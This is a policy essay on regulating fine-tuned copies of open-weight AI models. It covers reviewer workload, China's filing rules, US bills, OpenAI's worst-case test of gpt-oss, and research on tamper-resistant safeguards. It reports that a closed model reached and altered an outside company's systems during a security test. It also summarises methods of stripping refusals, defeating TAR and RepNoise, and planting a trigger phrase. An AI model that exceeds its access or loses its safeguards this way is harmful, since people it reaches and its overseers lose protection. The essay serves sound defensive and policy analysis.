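Any duty that requires an official to review a file on each modified model would take a lot of staff time. If each review takes one person two weeks, reviewing the roughly 6,000 models on Hugging Face that are labeled for one common kind of refusal removal would take 12,000 person-weeks, or 250 person-years at 48 working weeks a year. That total excludes ordinary fine-tunes.

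Unlabelled models can lose their refusals too, so a regulator who wanted to find accidental removals would have to check many more models. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, though some are originals and many are probably near-duplicates. The table shows the person-years needed for reviews of different lengths, assuming a 37.5-hour week.

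| Time per model | 6,000 labelled models | 200,000 text-generation models |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3.3 | 111 |
| One day | 25 | 833 |
| Two weeks | 250 | 8,333 |

An agency could spend an hour on each labelled model, and perhaps a day. An hour is long enough to review automated test results and decide whether to investigate, but not to discover that a model behaves well until someone adds a secret phrase, as one of Qi and colleagues' models did.

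Some of the 250 person-years of work would also recur each year. The number of labelled models rose from about 600 to 6,000 in two years, an average of 2,700 a year, and reviewing that many new models would require a permanent staff of about 112. The number of staff needed is probably higher, because growth from such a small base was almost certainly faster towards the end of the two years. The calculation also leaves out appeals, repeat applications and models that someone changes slightly and reposts.

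### Reviewing only the popular copies

Supporters of direct duties can fairly reply that most of those models hardly matter. If a few popular copies account for most of the use, a regulator could review only those.

The saving could be large. Suppose downloads follow a pattern often seen in online popularity, where the second most popular item gets half as many as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. The share going to the top k of N models is then

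(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N)

With 6,000 models, the top 10 would get 32% of all downloads and the top 100 would get 56%. Reviewing the top 100 at two weeks each would take about four person-years, compared with 250 for all 6,000. If real downloads were more concentrated than this, the same reviews would cover a larger share of them.

The public figures don't show whether downloads are concentrated in a few modified models. The software developer who claims 13 million downloads across 3,500 modified models would average about 3,700 per model, but that average could reflect an even spread or a few very popular models. Özcan and colleagues looked at the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025, whether modified or not. Five were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, so a regulator would have to keep revising its list of popular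 models. Some of the ten were about 400 times larger than others, so a ranking by downloads alone could lead reviewers to examine a small model that runs on a laptop and ignore a far more capable one that few people can run.

Even a perfect ranking by use would leave two problems. Modified copies of the same original are close substitutes, so if the regulator removed the most popular one, its users could switch to the next within minutes. Share of downloads is also a poor measure of the danger of a rare attack. Dealing with copies that account for 56% of downloads wouldn't prevent 56% of poisonings, because a poisoner needs only one copy and can take it from anywhere in the list.

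A duty that applied only above a certain number of downloads would do some good against more common harms, such as scams, as long as nobody relied on it to prevent the worst ones. Many scammers presumably use whatever model is easiest to find, and making that model slightly worse would deter some of them. Modifiers could split their downloads among several accounts to stay under the limit, so the regulator would need a rule for adding those downloads together.

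### Modifiers the law can't reach

A regulator can't fine someone who posts a model under an invented name until it finds out who they are. The police sometimes identify such people in serious criminal cases, but they are unlikely to try over a missing registration form. If the person lives abroad, the regulator needs help from another government, which may see nothing wrong with what the person did. Large foreign companies are easier to influence because they usually want to sell in the regulator's country.

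*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an academic analysis of the AI Act, finds possible loopholes for non-commercial models, for open-source models and for fine-tuning as a model passes from one developer to the next. A hobbyist who modifies an open-weight model and gives away the result might fit all three.

Private use is harder still to regulate. A person who downloads an ordinary model, removes its refusals at home and never shares the result leaves no public record. A law could forbid this, but regulators couldn't enforce it without searching people's computers. In practice, the ban would matter only after an arrest for something else, when a modified model found on a laptop might support a further charge. Duties on modifiers therefore apply mostly to people who publish or sell modified models, and miss careful attackers who keep theirs private.

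### The cost to everyone else

Most of the burden would fall on companies and researchers, because they are most of the people the law can reach. Modifying a model costs far less than training one, so small firms can do it, and their numbers can grow quickly. Williams and colleagues report that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers adapt OpenAI's models, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of that year. Not all of those customers will have fine-tuned a model, but a regulator designing a register that spring would have planned for too few by the end of the year.

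For a small firm, the paperwork can easily cost more than the modification. The 10-million-token fine-tune in the earlier example took about $100 of computing. If an employee whose time costs $100 an hour spent two weeks preparing the safety file, that would add $7,500. A large company would hardly notice this, but a start-up that tries 30 versions of a model before keeping one would notice if every version needed a file. Applying the duty at release instead of at training would help considerably, because the start-up would then pay for only one file.

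Williams and colleagues fear that heavy duties would push small firms out of the market and concentrate it further. Hacker and Holweg would offer templates and let small firms rely on established codes of conduct, but would leave those firms' liability for harm unchanged. This seems about right for firms that handle harmless data. Exempting small modifiers entirely would be a mistake, because they include nearly everyone who removes refusals.

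Researchers have a particular reason to object to an approval rule. Qi and colleagues removed refusals to show how easily it could be done, and an approval rule would have made them apply for permission to demonstrate a flaw in products already on sale. Notifying the regulator would have delayed them less, as would an exemption for experiments on models that never leave a laboratory. Williams and colleagues' allowance for restricted environments is roughly such an exemption. Researchers who want to publish modified weights so that others can check their results would still have to justify it, but in most cases they could publish their measurements instead.

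### China's two routes

China already treats companies that change a model differently from those that only use it. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to both open and closed models, and Özcan and colleagues describe them as focused mainly on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. A company that offers the Chinese public a service that can influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. Since 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has also allowed a simpler registration with its local offices for services that directly call a model someone else has filed.

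A service running on weights that its operator has fine-tuned no longer calls the filed model directly, so on the natural reading it needs a full filing of its own, even if the operator changed very little. The distinction is crude but easy to apply, because officials only have to ask whose weights the service runs on. It puts a harmless customer-service fine-tune through the same procedure as a dangerous one, which gives small firms a reason not to modify filed models.

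The filing requirement in China's Interim Measures is probably the closest existing rule to a licence for fine-tunes. It works because it regulates services, and a company serving the Chinese public has an address and needs to stay online. The Measures don't cover someone who modifies a model for private use, and they seem poorly suited to someone who only uploads weights. They were also written largely to control what chatbots tell the public, so a filing is weak evidence that anyone tested whether the model could help with a pathogen.

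### Bills in Congress

The American bills of 2026 focus on the companies that build the most advanced models. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced one of the main bills, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. Its requirements would depend on the developer's size and include model cards (public summaries of what a model does and how its makers tested it), according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. The largest developers would also face independent audits, the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports.

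Grading duties by size protects small firms, but Williams and colleagues call size, among other criteria, a poor guide to risk. If the act defined a frontier developer by the compute that a person uses or intends to use, as California's SB 53 does, someone who removed a frontier model's refusals would have no duties.

The act's emergency power might matter more for modified models. PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary of the bill, describes how the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. If that power applied to any model, whoever made it, the secretary could use it against a modified copy without first deciding whether the modifier was a developer. An order would work only if someone obeyed it, so it could stop a company from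 renting out the copy but could do nothing about copies on private machines.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page tracking the bill's progress, shows that the House sent it to two committees when it was introduced. If the bill hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. According to Stan (2026), *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, the bill would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. It would also override state AI laws. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing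 how much power the government should have.

The plan is to cover models with the most advanced capabilities. Read literally, that would include a copy with its refusals removed, as Altman's proposed threshold would have. But Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models, and these companies don't release the weights of their most capable models, so outsiders can't remove the refusals and repost them. A block on release also works best when a company announces its plans and asks permission first. The government could usefully block an open-weight model only before the original developer publishes the weights.

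## Approving the original model in its most dangerous modified form

A regulator could avoid reviewing fine-tunes by assuming that someone will remove the refusals. Before release, testers would remove them and measure how much the modified model could help someone do harm. The regulator would approve the original only if the result was acceptable. In the hypothetical case at the start, little about the stranger's copy would then surprise the regulator, because the testers would already have examined one much like it.

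The number of reviews would fall from hundreds of thousands to perhaps a few dozen a year, one for each very capable original model. A compute threshold would be a reasonable way to choose these models.

### From an attacker's budget to a decision

The testers first have to decide which attacker to imitate. A teenager with a laptop, a criminal gang and a government laboratory can do very different things to the same model, so the regulator sets a budget of money, skill and time, and the testers modify the model within it. At a minimum they remove its refusals, and with more money they also train it on dangerous subjects. They then measure what the modified model can do and compare it with what the same attacker could already get elsewhere.

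Call W the highest score on a test of dangerous capability that an attacker with this budget could get out of the model, and A the highest score the attacker could get out of models already available. The regulator might approve the release only if

W < L and W − A < G

where L limits how dangerous any released model may be, and G limits how much one release may add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 60 and G is 5. A model that scores 20 as released and 52 after modification passes if the best available model, also modified, scores 50. It fails if the best available model scores 40. The 20 plays no part in the decision.

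Testers can't observe W directly. They know only the best score they reached, and a more skilled attacker might do better. So they probably underestimate W, which makes the model look safer than it is. Underestimating A makes the model look more dangerous than it is, because the release then seems to add more than it does. A regulator can allow for underestimates of W by setting L some way below the level it fears.

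The budget matters as much as the limits. A few dollars would cover little more than removing refusals. A budget of hundreds of millions would be pointless, because someone with that much money could train a comparable model instead.

The two limits can also point to different decisions.

| Worst-case result | Adds little to what is available | Adds a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Below L | Approve | Delay, or ask for more evidence |
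| Above L | Refuse, but with little effect | Refuse |

In the bottom-left case, where a foreign developer has already published an equally dangerous model, refusing a second one protects almost nobody. The regulator would probably still have to refuse, because otherwise one reckless release abroad would remove the limit for everyone, but the domestic developer would have a fair complaint.

A model could fail this test as a download but pass as a paid service, because testers of the service could leave the company's filters and monitoring in place and see what a determined customer could still get the model to do. The approval would then cover only the paid service.

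### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, and whether releasing that model would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's safety policy defines High capability in biology as the ability to give novices meaningful extra help towards making a known biological threat.

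Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated the danger from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. A regulator can't use that rate to judge modified copies. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and could spend a seven-figure sum in dollars on computing, but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's staff played this attacker, using the company's best methods. They removed the model's refusals, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cyberattacks. They didn't publish the modified weights.

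The $1 million budget was generous. At the computing prices assumed earlier, it buys about 6×10²³ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as the 10-million-token fine-tune used. That is only about 1/67 of the EU's threshold for the trillion-weight model, so a test on this scale covers many modifications that a compute threshold misses. Neither approach covers modifications that fall between the two amounts. Someone who spent $20 million modifying that model would go well beyond anything the testers had tried, but the EU would not treat them as the provider of a new model until they had spent about $67 million.

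OpenAI's staff reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero while keeping its general abilities. Test scores from the released version can be misleading. On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat human experts, whose score OpenAI put at about 20%.

| Compared with | Biology | Cyberattacks |
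|---|---|---|
| o3, a closed OpenAI model below High | One point better on one in-house test, worse on the others | Equal or worse |
| Three leading open-weight models | Generally better, often only slightly | No comparison |
| Human experts | Better on some written questions, worse at finding faults in laboratory procedures | No measured baseline |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run more biology tests. On average, the modified model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than an open-weight DeepSeek model that could search the web.

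The modifications made little difference to the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so it had no refusals to remove, and the extra training brought no clear gain. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack on any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker searching for flaws in published code could tolerate that many failures, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

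OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss after its internal safety group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. On most biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the released version.

The comparison was cautious in one respect, because OpenAI didn't modify the rival open-weight models and so probably underestimated A and overstated what gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why they may have underestimated W. They had fairly little specialist data, gave the model only simple tools, and didn't try restoring the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some results were uncertain by several percentage points.

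A licensing authority should also worry that OpenAI chose the attacker, carried out the attack, set the pass mark and decided whether its own product had passed. SecureBio and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave feedback, but OpenAI made the release decision. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's staff held back. Still, a half-hearted attack produces the same low score as a safe model, and a developer that wants to release its model has no commercial reason to find out which of the two explains the score. An authority could hire a separate team to attack the model and pay it more for reaching higher scores.

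### Newer models and the EU's Code of Practice

Comparable published tests of the open-weight models of 2026 are hard to find. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyberattacks, but only after anyone could download them. A test that late can help a government judge the danger, but the government can no longer block the release.

The gpt-oss result offers little reassurance about current models. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released in July 2025, as High in biology. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as the institute found in cyberattacks, some may have reached that level in early 2026. This is a guess that applies a finding about cyberattacks to biology, and a proper worst-case test could show it to be wrong. Wallace and colleagues thought that even small open models might reach High if progress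 continued at a similar pace.

The EU comes close to asking for worst-case tests in its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary and is one way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to test their systemic-risk models with techniques that match what realistic misusers could do. They also agree to treat the ease of removing a model's safeguards as a source of risk, and to use safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model.

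It is hard to see how a developer that intends to publish weights could keep those promises without testing a version of the model with its refusals removed. But the code doesn't specify how large a budget to assume an attacker has, and developers largely decide for themselves what risk is acceptable. Meta, a major publisher of open-weight models, declined to sign the code in 2025, so it had to show compliance in some other way.

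### The dispute over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 originally set something close to a worst-case test. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which analyzes the March 2024 version, the bill's main criterion was whether a model had a "hazardous capability". Such a model could enable mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or comparably severe harm. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

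The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause "without access to a covered model", meaning any model large enough for the bill to apply. Read literally, this is a stricter comparison than OpenAI's. A developer could not have excused a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one, because the rival's model would usually have been covered too. The long series of small increases in danger described earlier would therefore have eventually reached the limit. Wallace and colleagues also warn about such a series, and recommend judging open-weight releases by their absolute danger as well as by how much danger they add.

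Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and for later modifications, and certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A developer that couldn't rule out the capability could still train the model under safeguards and test it afterwards. If the tests didn't rule it out either, the developer had to take reasonable steps before release to prevent people from using the model or a derivative of it to cause critical harm. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

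Under the bill, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. If that cost was $200 million, the maximum penalties would be $20 million and $60 million. Developers would not be penalised for an honest mistake if they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model, though a developer that had already published the weights could stop only its own copies.

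Legislators later dropped the pre-training certification. The final version required the developer to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm from the model or its derivatives, so the original developer would still have had to plan for someone else removing the refusals.

Opponents argued that developers cannot foresee or control everything other people do with their models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made this case in August 2024 and warned that the bill would badly hurt open development. Opponents also said companies would stop publishing weights if they faced penalties for what strangers did with them.

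Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, and its sponsors replied that it required reasonable care, not perfect foresight. They also pointed to its high compute and cost thresholds, which exempted start-ups and academics. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, but an amendment limited this duty to copies they still controlled.

The reply is convincing on foresight. A developer may not be able to predict every misuse, but by 2024 anyone publishing weights could predict that people would remove the refusals, and could test the model without them at modest cost. The reply is less convincing on the end of open release. If a model is too dangerous without its refusals, and nobody can make them permanent, the only way left to take reasonable care is to keep the weights private. The critics were therefore right about the effect on the most capable models, though that effect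 may be what the public should want.

The "reasonable care" standard would also have left developers unsure how well-funded and skilled an attacker they had to plan for. A regulator could settle this by publishing the attacker budget to assume in tests and the mark a model must reach to pass. But Governor Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because he thought a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could overlook smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous. The same objection applies to any scheme that uses compute to choose which original models to test.

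### Open-weight models and the American review

The voluntary federal review that began in 2026 apparently excludes open-weight models. On 4 August, officials told AI companies at a private White House meeting that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under the new framework, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported the same exemption for American models. The framework is still unpublished, so outsiders are relying on people who attended the meeting or were briefed.

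The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* gives competition with China as the likely motive. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that week that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. The second point is a reason to keep the review flexible, but it doesn't explain why only closed models should go through it.

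The exemption seems to have survived into November. In late September, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as voluntary. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials have more recently discussed making American firms disclose their use of Chinese models, but have not restricted those models.

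It may not last. Jay Clayton, who chairs the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, has warned that people can use open-source models for "nefarious" purposes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. His group's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around the start of February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds that some members of both parties in the next Congress want compulsory rules for the most advanced models, although divided government makes any law uncertain.

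Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants to end the exemption for open models. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that any reason for reviewing closed models applies equally to open ones. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached and altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be strange if publishing the weights exempted version 1.2 from tests that version 1.1 needed.

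He also responds to the objection that reviewing open-weight models is futile because anyone can remove their safeguards. He replies that closed models can lose their safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that the chance that someone will remove a safety feature is no reason to leave it out. He is right about fine-tuning, as Qi and colleagues showed with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Distillation is a weaker example, because it produces a second model and leaves the first one's safeguards intact.

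Worst-case testing is a better answer to the futility objection than the one he gives, because the objection works against a review that checks whether a model refuses, but not against one that removes the refusals first. The released version also matters when a model does damage that nobody intended, as Muse Spark 1.1 did, because most people will run it unmodified.

MacCarthy accepts that a review must be backed by a ban on models that fail it. He thinks American law could reach the hosts and cloud companies that most users depend on, and that the harder problem is facilities abroad, where the US would need China's cooperation. He would make passing the review a condition of access to the American market for every model, open or closed, which would give China a reason to cooperate. Exempting open-weight models gives up that leverage and gets nothing in return. He may overrate the leverage,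 since a Chinese developer that publishes its weights for free doesn't need American customers the way a company selling a service does.

### The companies' letter

The exemption followed a lobbying campaign. On 22 July more than 200 start-ups wrote to the administration opposing restrictions on access to foreign models, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. Two days later another letter, published as Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. It had 25 signatories at first and more than 70 by CBS News' count. By 3 August it had more than 270, including OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a copy of the letter that is kept up to date.

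The signatories admit that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still oppose prohibition, partly because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and partly because if people rely on a few closed models, a flaw or outage in one affects everyone who depends on it.

Many of these companies stand to gain from open weights. CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* notes that Nvidia sells the chips people run open models on, and that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir had publicly argued that such models would help control AI costs. Anthropic sells access to closed models. It didn't sign, and its chief executive wants mandatory reviews of both open and closed models. Everyone in this argument, except perhaps MacCarthy, has a stake in the outcome.

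Both sides oppose a general ban on open models. MacCarthy calls it "a terrible idea", and the letter is mainly an argument against it. They disagree about what to do when a model fails a test. The signatories want policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and prefer protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A worst-case test can only predict harm, so anyone who insisted on demonstrated harm would have to reject the test. As with duties on modifiers, waiting for evidence of harm makes more sense for scams than for biological weapons.

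Some supporters of open weights already accept a test before release. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from a pro-competition think tank, would protect leading AI companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each passed independent risk evaluations. The institute concedes that the range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish may be narrow. How narrow depends on whether the evaluators remove the models' refusals before testing. OpenAI signed the letter and also tested gpt-oss in its most dangerous modified form.

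In the United States, a developer denied permission to publish weights could also challenge the denial as unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but still recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. For a worst-case test, those protections would probably be a published standard, a deadline for the decision and a quick appeal to a court.

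### What changes after the approval

Testers can try only the modifications they think of and can afford, while other people can go on modifying published weights for years. Well-funded companies do train other people's open-weight models further for ordinary commercial purposes. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. A team with a large collection of virology data could do the same, and a worst-case test would cover its model only if the testers had used similar data and a similar budget.

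Better tools can make an approved model more dangerous even if nobody changes its weights. Wallace and colleagues list several they didn't try, including specialist software, combinations of models, and systems in which a model assigns parts of a task to copies of itself. Someone may build a much better version of any of these the month after a model is approved and connect it to that model.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the limit is 60, a model's worst-case score is 50, and better tools raise that score by 4 points a year. The model reaches the limit after two and a half years. If the price of computing also halves every two years, an attacker's $1 million will buy in four years what $4 million buys now. Testers should therefore use the budget an attacker is likely to have late in the model's life rather than on the day of release.

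The EU's Code of Practice similarly requires its signatories to leave a safety margin for improvements in a model's capabilities after the assessment. Nobody knows how large that margin should be, but the work by Davidson and others described earlier suggests it could be substantial.

A regulator could retest approved models every year. If a closed model failed, the company could add safeguards or withdraw it. If an open-weight model failed, the regulator could warn people and set a stricter limit for the next release, but it could not recall the copies already downloaded. The harm from mistakenly approving a model shrinks as more capable ones are released, since an attacker will usually prefer the newest model that works. It shrinks much less if regulators have kept the newer models below the limit, because the old one may then be the most dangerous model available to download.

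## Safeguards built to survive fine-tuning

If a model kept refusing dangerous requests no matter how anyone changed its weights, a regulator could approve the original and ignore modified copies. Researchers have tried two main ways to get closer to this. One is to train the model so that later fine-tuning fails to restore dangerous behaviour. The other is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a copy without refusals can provide less of that material.

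In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a survey of 16 unsolved problems, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards. Researchers can still hope to raise tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard works after someone with the weights tries to remove it. For a regulator, the main question is how many resources the attempt takes.

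### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known method of the first kind is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They first train a model to do badly on questions about weapons-related science. Then they repeatedly play the attacker. They fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples), measure what the copy has regained, and adjust the original so that the same attack would regain less. Each adjustment tries to reduce

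a × (what the simulated attack regains) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

where a and b set how much each part counts. For biology, the team set a to 4 and b to 1. Without the second part, the method could succeed by turning the weights into random noise, which would leave a model with no dangerous abilities and no useful ones either.

Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, and then attacked it with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, most of them 500 steps long. They measured dangerous knowledge with four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing scores 25%.

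| Subject | Unprotected model | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attacks | Ordinary accuracy, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

In biosecurity, the same attacks brought models with other safeguards back to between 61% and 66%, so TAR looked like a large improvement. But it also lowered ordinary accuracy by an average of 10.6 percentage points, which few developers would accept in a product that has to compete with rivals.

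The team also tried TAR on refusals, with much weaker results. After fine-tuning attacks, the protected model gave harmful answers in 63.9% of tests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary version of Llama. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. It would therefore do very little to justify an approval that depended on the model refusing harmful requests.

### Repeating the tests

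In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran three of the original attacks on the published TAR model, five times each, with the original code. Several of them had also worked on the 2023 fine-tuning experiments. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but the best run of each attack scored above 60%, not far below the unprotected model.

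The original report averaged over attacks, which makes sense for estimating what a typical attempt achieves. But an attacker can make many attempts and keep the best one. If an attack works one time in five, someone who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text that the method was never meant to suppress, and this too largely restored the dangerous knowledge. The new text is unlikely to have taught the model that knowledge, so this is good evidence that TAR had hidden it rather than removed it. They found the same with RepNoise, a second method, which is supposed to erase harmful information from a model. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples brought back much of the model's harmful behaviour. People could therefore undo such a safeguard by accident as well as deliberately.

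The TAR paper first claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but a later version claims only "hundreds of steps". Other tests support the lower claim. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports successful attacks on every method it tested for suppressing hazardous biological knowledge in finished models, with fine-tuning especially effective. Casper and colleagues found that developers often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best result in independent tests was several hundred steps.

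Measuring only resistance to fine-tuning may also be a mistake. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) got harmful answers from protected models without any fine-tuning, raising the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the case. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study of three small open-weight models, argues for the same reason that researchers have defined tamper resistance too narrowly.

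### Leaving the knowledge out

If training can only hide what a model has learned, it may be better to stop the model learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on unfiltered text, and for the others they removed documents that might teach biology relevant to weapons.

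The stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list that another model had compiled from specialist papers. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A less strict version used the list in the main phase, but in the final phase it sent the flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

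O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the same kind of biology questions that Tamirisa and colleagues had used. They had found that always picking the longest answer would get 46% right, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that never showed the model the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models showed no loss of performance on unrelated subjects.

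The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous text. So a company that fine-tuned a filtered model on harmless data would be unlikely to accidentally teach it about pathogens.

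This result is considerably better than TAR's, with almost no loss of performance in ordinary use. However, the models were small and not competitive with others of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues say their attacks give only a lower bound on what a skilled attacker could recover.

The researchers also tried adding false information about the removed subjects. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology taught them what biology questions are usually like.

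### What filtering doesn't reach

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking made models worse at using it, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

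How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help, so the model may add little. But an expert knows better than a novice what to look for, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model that has learned a subject is better at searching for information on it than one that hasn't.

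Filtering training data doesn't make refusals last. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A detailed fact about a virus appears in relatively few documents, while a willingness to go along with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. If they are right, filtering can limit what a model can reveal about pathogens once its refusals are removed, but can't stop it from writing abuse or helping with a scam.

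Virology suits filtering because it has its own vocabulary and journals, so a developer can remove most of it from the training data and still sell a model that drafts contracts and writes software. Material useful for cyberattacks is much harder to separate out, because finding a flaw in a program to fix it takes nearly the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it, and much of that knowledge is ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem. TAR did lower a model's score on cybersecurity questions, but those were multiple-choice questions, which don't test whether a model can break into a network. This weakness is serious because the leading open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks.

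A filter can also be too narrow. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing an entire scientific field can produce a durable safeguard, but removing a niche topic within it does not. Removing the whole field hurts legitimate users such as vaccine researchers, who would have to restore the missing knowledge themselves, just as someone planning a poisoning would.

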